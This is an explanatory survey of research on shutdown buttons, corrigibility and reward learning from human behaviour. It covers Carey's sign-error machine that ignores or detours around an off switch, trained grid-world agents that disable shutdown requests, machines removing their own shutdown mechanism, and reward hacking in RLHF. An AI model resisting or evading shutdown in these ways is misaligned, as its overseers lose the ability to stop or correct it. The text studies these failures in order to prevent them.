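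Suppose Alice pays extra for quiet rooms, but Rob's model includes price and not noise. When she orders an expensive room on a quiet street, Rob assumes that she usually likes low prices and has made a mistake, so it books a cheap room on a loud street instead. More orders make Rob more certain of how much she cares about price, but it can't learn that she cares about noise, because its model lacks that feature. Extra features make the robot less likely to treat an order as a mistake, because they give it more ways to explain the order. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

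### A trial period of obedience

Another proposal is policy mixing, in which the robot sometimes obeys blindly and otherwise uses its own judgement. If the share of blind obedience falls to zero over time, the robot still eventually reaches the maximum advantage. The simplest version is a trial period in which it obeys every order.

The robot can use the trial to test its model. For each order, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. With the right features, the actions should match for every order that isn't dominated. If they differ too often, the robot is probably missing features, and it continues to obey after the trial ends. In the simulations, a robot with a ten-order trial did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

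This check is best at finding models that are badly incomplete. If the robot's model has only one feature, it can explain orders for just two of the ten actions, the ones with the highest and lowest scores, and many orders will therefore reveal the problem. If the model has nine of the ten features, the check will almost never detect that one is missing. When nine numbers describe each of ten randomly drawn actions, any given action is almost always the best under some set of weights, so the model can explain each order taken alone.

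### A sign error

In Carey's version of the game, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The machine can take a safe route worth 1 to the human, or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ. In 90 per cent of runs, the machine has this reward function. In the other 10 per cent, a programmer has mistyped the minus as a plus, so the machine calculates the risky route's value as 2 + 52θ. In every run, the machine treats its reward function as correct and is uncertain only about θ.

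| Value of the risky route | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| To the human | 2 | −50 |
| To a faulty machine | 2 | 54 |

A working machine learns θ from her orders and chooses accordingly. A faulty machine always takes the risky route, because it estimates a reward of 2 or 54 for that route and only 1 for the safe one. In 5 per cent of runs, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. She loses 50 in each of these runs, whatever she orders, which lowers her average by 2.5. She gets at most 2 in the half of runs where θ is 0, and 1 in the 45 per cent where θ is 1 and the machine works. Her best possible average is therefore 1 + 0.45 − 2.5 = −1.05, so she would do better without the machine.

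Carey then adds a point on the risky route where the human can order a shutdown, which is worth 0. The machine treats this order as evidence about θ and decides for itself whether to comply. A faulty machine expects 2 or 54 from continuing and 0 from stopping, so it continues whatever it concludes about θ. Stopping is dominated, like the middle action in Milli and colleagues' example. In the off-switch game's terms, Δ is negative because the machine's belief rules out a negative U and allows a chance below 1 per cent that the human makes a mistake.

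The next machine is hard-coded to shut down whenever the human tells it to. She can now order the safe route every time and press the button if the machine takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. The risky route is worth 2 to her when θ is 0, even if the machine is faulty, so she can raise her average to 1.45 by ordering that route when θ is 0 and using the first strategy only when θ is 1.

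How badly she fares without the hard-coded button depends on the numbers in the example. If the harm from the faulty machine's mistake were less than 29 instead of 50, or if fewer than about 6 per cent of machines were faulty, her best average would be positive. The machine would ignore the order to stop regardless of these numbers, even if the fault were very rare or the harm small.

### How the patches fail

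Hard-coded shutdown works only if the machine goes where the button is. Carey next adds a detour that lets the machine avoid the button without a penalty. A faulty machine takes the detour because it calculates that a shutdown would lose 2 or 54 and could happen only through human error. The human's best average payoff falls back to −1.05.

One patch is to reward the machine for shutting down. Carey's 2018 version sets the bonus at 100, more than the machine can earn any other way. Both the faulty machine and the working one now go to the button and stop. Neither does anything harmful or useful, so the game is worth 0 to the human.

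Another patch is utility indifference, the matching reward for shutdown that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Soares and colleagues used for their own button. Carey tests a simple version that calculates this reward when the machine reaches the button. If a faulty machine would lose 0.01 by taking the detour, it goes to the button and lets her stop it. If it would gain 0.01, it takes the detour, and she loses 50 whenever θ is 1.

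| Game | What a faulty machine does | Human's average |
|---|---|---|
| No button | Takes the risky route | −1.05 at best |
| Button, but the machine decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | −1.05 at best |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Stops | 0.9 or more |
| Hard-coded shutdown, free detour | Avoids the button | −1.05 at best |
| The same, with a bonus of 100 for shutdown | Stops, as does a working machine | 0 |
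| Indifference, detour costs 0.01 | Stops | 0.9 or more |
| Indifference, detour pays 0.01 | Avoids the button | −1.05 at best |

The success of indifference here is fragile, because changing a side payment by 0.02 determines whether the human loses 50. Carey sees no reason to expect the detour to leave the machine worse off, since it might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. The detour can also represent a machine removing its own shutdown mechanism or building a helper without one.

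Adjusting the payment to balance the detour exactly doesn't solve the problem. The machine would then have no preference between its options, and the theory doesn't determine which it would choose. Requiring it to defer to the human in a tie would make it defer wherever it could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) accepts that indifference does not cancel a separate incentive to press or disable the button, and advises designers to make tampering use up substantial resources. An indifferent car-making machine would then prefer to use those resources to make cars. This advice is reasonable for a physical button and a machine with few options, but it is harder to follow for a capable machine with many ways to avoid shutdown, because every one of them has to use up resources.

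Carey and Everitt later identified the conditions that utility indifference needs in general. An indifferent agent plans as if no shutdown order will come. To conclude that it will shut down when it should, they have to assume that every instruction has some chance of occurring and that shutdown does no harm on average. They also have to assume that the agent's planning leaves the human informed enough to give the order and the agent able to carry it out. An agent that builds helpers without off switches, for example, may be unable to carry it out. A variant, causal indifference, avoids this problem by making the agent plan for both outcomes while ignoring its own influence on which one occurs, but it still gives the agent no reason to keep the human informed.

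Trained agents fail in a way that resembles Carey's detour. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes experiments in a small grid world where the agent passes a tile that usually sends a shutdown request, unless it has first pressed a button that disables the requests. Agents that couldn't refuse a request pressed the button in 62.5 per cent of runs in one environment and 79.7 per cent in another, and shut down in fewer than 2 per cent.

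Rewarding the agents for accepting shutdown hardly changed their behaviour. Even when this reward was four times the reward for reaching the goal, they accepted shutdown in only about 9 per cent of runs. This may be partly because all the agents had first practised refusing shutdown. In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, some of which triggered a request to change their goal. When the reward for accepting the change was large, they often ignored other fruit and pursued the fruit that triggered the request, much as Carey's machine pursued its bonus.

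A theorem by Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad restates, covers most of these failures. It extends what Soares and colleagues proved about their button to any agent that meets six assumptions. Unless such an agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed, it will try to prevent the press or to cause it. Carey's bonus moves the machine from trying to prevent the press to trying to cause it, and indifference is meant to leave it with no reason to do either.

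### Why the earlier theorems do not apply

The original off-switch theorem and Milli and colleagues' result both assume that the machine's beliefs about the reward are sound. In Carey's games, the machine is uncertain about θ but certain of a false formula that turns θ into reward. Learning θ perfectly would not help, because the machine would still calculate a value of 54 for an action worth −50. When it disobeys the human, it can therefore make her worse off, even though it expects to help each time.

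Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the main difference between their approach and indifference was that their machine allows for the possibility that its estimate of utility is wrong. Carey's example shows that the machine has to allow for the specific error it has. Carey chose a sign error for simplicity, and says that a wrong prior would cause the same problem and a wrong discount rate would cause a similar one.

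### Can a better model catch the error?

One reply is to give the machine more hypotheses. This works very well in Carey's game if one of them is true. Suppose the machine has the faulty formula but gives some probability to the correct one, and expects the human to be wrong about shutdown one time in a hundred. An order to stop is then about a hundred times more likely if continuing would lead to a loss of 50 than if it would lead to a gain. The machine will obey the order if it initially gave the correct formula a probability of just over 1 per cent.

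Thorstad makes a similar argument about Thornley's theorem. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, so an agent that would otherwise resist may stop when someone asks. Thorstad adds that anyone who expects resistance must argue that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Carey's faulty machine is confused in this way, since none of its hypotheses includes the possibility that continuing could be bad. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely designers are to build such a machine without noticing.

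Carey thinks this kind of error is quite realistic. To be safe against every such error, a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to rely on approximations, which can contain errors of their own. A designer who thought of the sign error could include it as a hypothesis, but could also simply correct the sign.

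With a more flexible model, the designer doesn't have to list each error in advance, which is why Milli and colleagues advise including extra features. But flexible models need more data. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) points out that a single correction from a person provides little information relative to the number of things a model might be missing.

Another approach is for the machine to check whether any of its hypotheses explains what the person is doing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built this check into a robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The arm estimates what the person wants and how well its best hypothesis fits the person's input. If every hypothesis fits badly, the arm learns little from that input.

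In their tests, 12 people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee. When they steered it away from a laptop, which was in its model, the arm assigned high confidence to the right explanation in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they steered it away from their own bodies, which were not in its model, it assigned low confidence to every explanation. In a separate study with 12 people, the method significantly reduced errors when people corrected something outside the arm's model, but made no significant difference when they corrected something inside it.

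The method failed when a missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. The arm then inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to be more common in richer models, which can fit almost any single input. So although surplus features make a robot more obedient, as Milli and colleagues found, they can also make it harder for the robot to detect that another feature is still missing.

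The two robots also respond differently to human input they can't explain. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys an order it can't explain, while the robot arm doesn't learn from a push it can't explain. The arm's response is sensible when someone is adjusting the path of a cup, but a machine that treated a shutdown order the same way would disregard it in exactly the cases where its model was wrong.

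Robust Bayesian methods have a similar limitation. "Safe Bayes", for example, gives each observation less weight than the standard rule when the model predicts badly. This protects a machine from becoming too sure of a wrong conclusion. But it would not stop Carey's faulty machine, which prefers to continue whether θ is 0 or 1, so learning more cautiously would not change its choice.

Carey also describes an error that Milli and colleagues' trial period would miss. Suppose a programming mistake makes the machine treat a good action and a bad action as the same, and it always performs the bad one. During the trial, the human keeps ordering the good action, and the machine appears to predict her perfectly, so it passes the check. After the trial, it performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the machine will never obey an order to stop.

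### Relying on one small part

Carey concludes that a shutdown button should not depend on the rest of the system being correct, because people need it most when something else has failed. The proposal is to have a small, simple module watch for shutdown orders. Ideally, its designers would rigorously verify its code. The arrangement has to meet three conditions, even if the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong:

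1. The module can override the machine's actions.
2. The machine has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The machine has some small incentive to keep it.

In its announcement *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Carey's research, endorses this as an additional line of defence for machines that learn their values.

Verifying a small module is much easier than making sure that an entire model of human values contains no serious error. But verifying the module's code can establish only the first of the three conditions. The other two concern the machine's incentives toward the module, which depend on the reward function that may be faulty. The hard-coded button in Carey's games worked whenever the machine reached it, but it was useless when the machine could take a detour around it without penalty. Carey thought it "quite feasible"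 to describe a system that meets all three conditions as an assistance game, but did not construct one.

Carey and Everitt later proposed an algorithm that requires safe shutdown and lets the machine pursue its goal only within that limit. Besides obedience, the algorithm has to check their two other conditions for a beneficial machine: that the human asks for shutdown whenever she should, and that stopping does no harm on average. Both checks require the human's true utility function. A designer who had that function could tell the machine to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

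Obedience alone doesn't require knowledge of human values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. For a simple robot, cutting the power is enough. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that switching off one that has passed its work to other agents might achieve nothing. A module that could deal with these cases would need to know a good deal about the world and would be harder to keep small and to verify.

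## When preferences are inferred with a wrong model of people

Carey's machine went wrong because its formula for the reward was false. A machine can also infer the wrong reward when the true one is among its hypotheses, if its model of how people act on their preferences is wrong. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so a machine that learns them from behaviour needs a model of how people choose. In the off-switch game, a refusal counts as evidence against an action only because, in the machine's model, people refuse bad actions more often than good ones.

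### From choices to preferences

Bayesian reward inference is reward learning by the standard rule of probability. A prior, P(θ), gives the probability of each possible set of preferences θ before the machine has seen the person do anything. A likelihood, P(ξ | θ), gives the probability that a person with preferences θ would behave in the way the machine observes, ξ. Together they give the posterior, the machine's belief afterwards:

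P(θ | ξ) = P(ξ | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(ξ | θ′) × P(θ′)

The sum runs over every candidate θ′. The likelihood is the model of the person, and most researchers have used noisy rationality for it.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses a poker hand to show how much this choice matters. Alice holds a full house that only four tens can beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want to win Bob's money, or to flatter him by letting him win a big pot. In this hand, the two motives give exactly opposite rewards.

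Suppose that if Alice wants money, calling is worth 10 to her when she has the better hand and −10 when she doesn't. If she wants Bob to win, these values are swapped. Folding is worth 0 either way. Rob thinks the two motives are equally likely and treats her as noisily rational with β = 4, so if calling is worth U to her, he expects her to call with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/4)). If she judges Bob's hand by the cards, she gives herself a 90 per cent chance of winning, so calling is worth 8 to her if she wants money and −8 if she wants Bob to win. If she judges it by his confidence, she gives herself a 10 per cent chance, and the 8 and −8 are swapped.

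| Rob's model of Alice | Chance she calls if she wants money | Chance she calls if she wants Bob to win | Rob's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| She judges by the cards | 0.88 | 0.12 | 88% that she wants money |
| She judges by Bob's confidence | 0.12 | 0.88 | 88% that she wants Bob to win |

If she calls again in a second hand like this one, Rob becomes 98 per cent sure of whichever conclusion he had reached. The two accounts predict her calls equally well, so he would never learn from more hands of the same kind that his model was wrong.

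*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) was an early attempt to build specific biases into the likelihood. One of its simulated agents overvalues whatever is close at hand and doesn't foresee that she will want to stop at a donut shop when she gets near it. An observer who assumed she planned well would wrongly conclude that she had set out to get donuts.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

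Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much worse a robot infers people's preferences when its model of them is wrong. They used simulated people, because an experimenter can't look up a real person's true reward to check the robot's answer. The simulated people chose actions with the Bellman equation, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Rational people used the correct equation, while eight kinds of biased people used altered versions that made them noisy, optimistic, short-sighted or irrational in some other way.

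The main tests used 20 random environments, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. The robot watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and performed the exact Bayesian update. When it had the correct model of each person, seven of the eight biases had some setting at which it learned more from the biased person than from a rational one. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. Optimism about chance events helped most. Chan and colleagues had expected the robot to learn most from rational people.

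A one-choice example from the same paper shows why. One option is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first option, so her choices reveal nothing about the size of θ. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes the first option 73 per cent of the time if θ is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if θ is 3, so anyone who watches her for long enough can work out θ.

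The effect also appeared in a driving simulator, where a driver merged between two cars and the robot had to infer which of four weights she put on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the robot learned almost nothing from her and its belief in the true weight stayed at about 25 per cent. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would run off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. The robot's belief in the true weight typically reached about 50 per cent after it observed her.

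These gains disappear if the model is wrong. When the robot treated biased people as noisily rational, it could give the true reward less probability than its prior had, in which case it would have done better to ignore their behaviour. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The robot assumes she considered both and infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her.

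An approximate model often removed most of the damage. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a robot that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. These results are encouraging, but the biases tested were all alterations of a single equation. Chan and colleagues point out that real people have a mixture of biases, including some not yet discovered.

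### People who teach, and people who don't

The simulated people in those tests did not account for the robot watching them. In an assistance game, the human may do better by teaching the robot, like the woman who made one paperclip and one staple to influence what the robot made next. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching.

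A literal human pursues her goal as if nobody were learning from her actions, and a literal robot interprets them on that assumption. A pedagogic human chooses actions that will inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she does this. Suppose the robot wants to know whether people may walk on the grass, and at first considers both answers equally likely. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal human uses the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. When a literal robot sees someone on the pavement, it concludes that the grass is off limits with probability two thirds. A pedagogic robot becomes certain that the grass is off limits, which is unjustified if the human was simply walking to her destination.

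Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in every game with a shared payoff. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones, and U for the payoff:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

A pedagogic human does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot is by definition their best partner. A human who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who ignores it. A literal human does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is their best partner. A pedagogic robot can therefore achieve the highest payoff, but it also risks the lowest. Mistaking a literal human for a pedagogic one is never better than the reverse mistake, and is usually worse.

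They then tested both robots on routes that 60 people had taken through small grids in an earlier experiment. Each tile colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for themselves. Others knew that a learner would see their route, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly, but not significantly, better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching.

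One reason is that people who try to teach don't always do it as the model assumes. The pedagogic model better described only 70 per cent of the participants asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, still higher than the literal robot's. The rest of its disadvantage must come from other differences between real teachers and the model, which Milli and Dragan did not identify.

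A more accurate model of people's behaviour can be worse at inferring their preferences, as Milli and Dragan showed by comparing two models on a small data set they constructed. (The paper misprints one of the figures, but the conclusion holds.) However, the example also depends on a wrong prior. The robot initially assigns equal probability to two preferences, although one is twice as common in the data, and the less accurate model happens to cancel this error. With the correct prior, the more accurate model would do just as well. Improving one part of a system can therefore make the whole worse if that part was compensating for a fault elsewhere.

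### Why simplicity is not enough

A machine could try to learn a model of the person and her preferences together by choosing the simplest combination that fits her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this use of Occam's razor fails, although the principle works well in much of science.

In their set-up, a person has a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her biases. The machine already knows her policy π, meaning what she does in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her. It looks for a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π. Without further assumptions, every reward function qualifies, because for any R there is a planner that turns it into π.

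The machine might therefore prefer the pair with the shortest computer program. No pair can be much simpler than π itself, since running the planner on the reward produces π. But three absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because a programmer who had a program for π could build each of them with a few more lines:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs π | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |
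| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also leaves behaviour unchanged. So a pair with exactly opposite preferences fits the behaviour as well as the true pair does, and its description is almost as short.

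The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as taking a maximum or reversing a sign are short. In a contrived language, the true pair could be a single symbol. The conclusion that Occam's razor favours the absurd pairs also depends on the true pair being considerably more complex than π. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. An account of someone's biases has to specify how strong each one is, and judgements of what counts as irrational vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions, so the account contains information that isn't in the person's behaviour. The sign-reversal result is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on this premise about complexity.

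They consider several replies. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem, since absurd pairs can also run quickly. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out the three pairs in the table, but other absurd pairs could split the complexity between the two. A more promising idea is to look inside the person's head. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether she decides by the cards or by Bob's confidence. But the engineer would have to know that the variable labelled "cards" really represents cards, and a brain has no labelled variables.

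People do manage to infer each other's preferences, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which people can't have learned from behaviour alone. Even the weak assumption that people get what they want more often than chance would allow rules out the reversed pair. It leaves the pair in which Alice wants exactly what she does, so the machine would also have to assume that people make mistakes. The argument therefore shows that a machine can't learn preferences without assumptions, but it doesn't establish how many it needs.

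Knowing that a person is irrational doesn't make a machine defer to her. Milli and colleagues showed that a robot can serve an error-prone person better by sometimes disobeying her. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe "the darker side of that argument", which is that a machine maximising such a person's reward would gain by overriding her decisions altogether, if only to make her pursue that reward more rationally.

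### How a small error becomes a large one

In practice, designers make the assumptions about people and get some of them slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a slightly wrong model of people leads to an inferred reward that is only slightly wrong.

In the worst case, a small error in a machine's model of a person can lead to a large error in the reward it infers. For any data set of continuous actions and any margin, however small, Hong and colleagues constructed a hypothetical person who stays within that margin of the model in every situation, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. This person departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, so Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

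Their positive result limits the average error:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the machine's estimate, and D is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model in the situations she visits. The constant c is positive if behaviour responds to preferences in a regular way, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition.

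The bound can also be loose, especially for people who plan far ahead. If the machine is wrong only about how much the person discounts the future, D is at most a constant times the error in the discount factor. With four actions and rewards no larger than 1, that constant is about 730 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, but 40,000 for 0.99 and 0.98.

Experimental results were more favourable. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then moved the machine's model of the human step by step from near-perfect play towards that policy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model got closer to the policy. But the machine had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and the test used the imitation policy as the "true" human instead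 of the players themselves.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. A reward function with tiny values and its negative are close together but rank plans in opposite orders. Their measure instead compares how two reward functions rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. They proved that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. The same is true of any error about how the person thinks her actions affect the world.

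This happens because very different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a reward function gives Alice a reward of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If she discounts each step by a factor of 0.9, the penalty is worth 900 when she enters, so the room has no effect on her choices. A machine that plans with a factor of 0.91 values the penalty at 910, so each visit gives it a net loss of 10. If every other reward is around 1, avoiding the room takes priority over everything else. Multiplying both the reward and the penalty by a thousand would leave Alice's behaviour unchanged but raise the machine's net loss to 10,000, so any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a large loss.

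Some errors are harmless. If people are noisily rational, a wrong value of β leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, for the same reason that it did no harm to Milli and colleagues' maximum-likelihood robot. Other errors may stay small if the machine considers only a limited set of rewards. For example, a prior that favoured simple preferences would rule out the room with the strange payments. Skalse and Abate say that their analysis is worst-case, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, and that a restricted set might avoid this. But the set must still contain the true reward, and a designer who narrows it too far recreates the problem of missing features, which made robots wrongly disobedient.

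### Preference models for language models

Language-model training raises these problems on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

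This is noisy rationality with β = 1, applied to a choice between two answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways raters violate it. They may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because different qualities stand out in each comparison. They also differ from one another, and inferring the mixture of their preferences requires rankings of three or more answers, because pairwise comparisons can't reveal it.

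When raters' preferences differ, the reward model can favour the wrong answer. Suppose six raters in ten prefer A by 4 units and the other four prefer B by 10. A wins about 59 per cent of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it higher, although B is better by 1.6 units on average. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a general proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, when preferences depend on something the learner can't see and the pairs are drawn uniformly, the model ranks options by how often they win, not by their average value.

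Shi and colleagues found a related distortion with a judge who always told the truth. Their language model predicted the outcomes of a simulated robot's pushes, and its estimates of accident risk were off by only 2.4 percentage points. The judge then saw pairs of possible outcomes and picked the one closer to what had happened. Bradley-Terry training on these answers moved 33 to 43 points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred under the conditions in question, because such an outcome can still win a comparison by resembling the real one. Training on the same comparisons with a likelihood that included the judge's actual rule did not cause this shift, so the comparisons themselves were sound. The shift reduced utility only modestly, by about 3 points per decision, and by under 1 point on average once the researchers excluded physically impossible outcomes.

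Results also depend on which answers are compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In its example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model's single parameter can raise one of the first two answers only by lowering the other. When 50 of the 60 comparisons are between the first and third answers, training raises the first. This pushes the second answer, which is the best, into last place and lowers the average reward. With ten comparisons of each pair, the average reward rises.

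Further training can magnify such errors, because it pushes the language model toward answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores with answers that people judge poor, as decision-making under misspecification. *The Specification Trap* (2025) traces the problem to the gap between "is" and "ought", which Armstrong and Mindermann also invoked. A ranking records which answer someone clicked in a particular context, and predicting those clicks perfectly would still not establish what is worth wanting.

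### Mistaking means for ends

A model of people can be wrong about what they are judging when they compare two options. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that serves her more vegetables is right in the first case, but in the second she would be happier with a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes this error as confusing reward, which is how good a situation is in itself, with value, which also includes the good things it is likely to lead to.

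Standard reward learning assumes that people compare two stretches of behaviour by the reward in each. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of the situation in which each stretch ends. They proved that if people do this, and the comparisons cover single steps and connect all the situations, the reward learned by the standard method equals the value function, apart from a constant, so the machine values every promising situation for its own sake.

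Their example has three states. A waiting state is worth 0 to the human and usually lasts a long time. It leads to an intermediate state worth −1, from which the machine can continue to a goal worth a large amount M and then return to the waiting state. Suppose M is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps. If the machine always continues to the goal, the human gets about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a value of 1. Under that reward, the machine gets 1 per step by staying in the intermediate state but only about 0.21 by going round the loop. It therefore stays there, and the human loses 1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

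Even a slight confusion of reward with value has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only this three-state example, and its exact definition of confusion is probably too strict for real systems, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. But they point to a similar failure in a 2018 experiment by other researchers on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

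The same mechanism could undermine an off switch. Suppose people want a machine to shut down and approve of each step it takes toward shutdown. If the machine learns to value those steps for their own sake, it has a reason to keep taking them and never finish. It would then stay on because of what it learned from people's approval, whereas the usual worry is that a machine will resist shutdown to achieve some other goal.

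## When the game repeats, feedback costs something and preferences change

Freedman and Gleave objected that a one-round game leaves out the opportunity cost of shutdown, since a real assistant would usually have more work to do the next day. They built a longer version of the off-switch game to see how much this matters.

### A hundred rounds

In their game, the machine chooses between conditional plans, which specify what it will do in every round for each answer the human might give. One such plan is "propose a, do it if she agrees, and shut off if she refuses". This reduces the many rounds to a single choice of the same form as in the original game. The machine can carry out a plan, shut itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human's verdict. Within a plan, it can also skip a round, which has a payoff of zero but leaves it running. The human can order a shutdown, but the machine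 decides whether to comply.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and there are two actions, *a* and *b*. Each use of *a* is worth −1 to the human and each use of *b* is worth 1, but the machine doesn't know either value. It proposes *a*, and she tells it to shut off. It correctly concludes that *a* is worth zero or less. In a one-round game it would shut off, but here it has 99 rounds left. It can skip the current round and propose *b* in the next one. If she agrees, the remaining rounds can be worth up to 99 to her, whereas shutting off is worth 0.

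The machine can gain by staying on even when b is probably bad. If it gives b only a 1 per cent chance of being worth 1, staying on is worth 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, because a rational human will refuse b if it is bad, and nothing is lost when she refuses. The off-switch theorem relies on the reasoning that asking a rational human can only help, which now gives the machine a reason to stay on and ask the next question.

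### A third reply

The machine's behaviour has reversed, but the human is better off, since she gets 99 instead of 0. The disobedience comes largely from the two-way button. In a single round, "don't do that" and "switch yourself off" have the same effect, so one reply can stand for both. Over 100 rounds their payoffs can differ by 99, and she can't give the first instruction without the second. A perfectly obedient machine would serve her worse, because she would have to either give up all the later rounds or approve a harmful action to keep the machine running. If she approved, the machine would take that as evidence that the action was good.

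Freedman and Gleave therefore add a third reply, "wait", which tells the machine not to do *a* but lets it stay on. If *b* is worth having, she now says "wait". If she says "shut off" instead, the machine infers that *b* is no good either, so it gains nothing by staying on and defers again.

This result depends on an exact tie, since a machine that receives the shutdown order expects a payoff of 0 whether it obeys or not. If it assigns a 1 per cent chance to her having meant "wait" and b being worth 1, staying on is again worth 0.99, provided her next answer is reliable. The repair also requires her to know everything the machine might propose later, because her order to shut off is no evidence about a third action, c, if she has never thought of c.

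Freedman and Gleave expect human error to be a bigger problem in the longer game, because a plan that branches over many rounds is much harder to judge than a single action. They suggest that the human approve only plans that stop for her answer before every small step. She can inspect a plan to check that it does this, and each step should be simple enough for her to judge correctly. But she then has to answer 100 questions in 100 rounds, or far more if the steps are smaller. The modeller chooses the size of a step. The original paper on assistance games treats making a paperclip as one action, but a modeller could equally count each bend in the wire, or running a whole factory, as one action.

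### What a question costs

If a question takes time and attention worth c, it lowers Δ by c. Rob gained 8 by asking Alice about a hotel that he valued at somewhere between −40 and 60, but only 0.5 when the range was −10 to 90. If c is 1, Rob should still ask in the first case but book without asking in the second.

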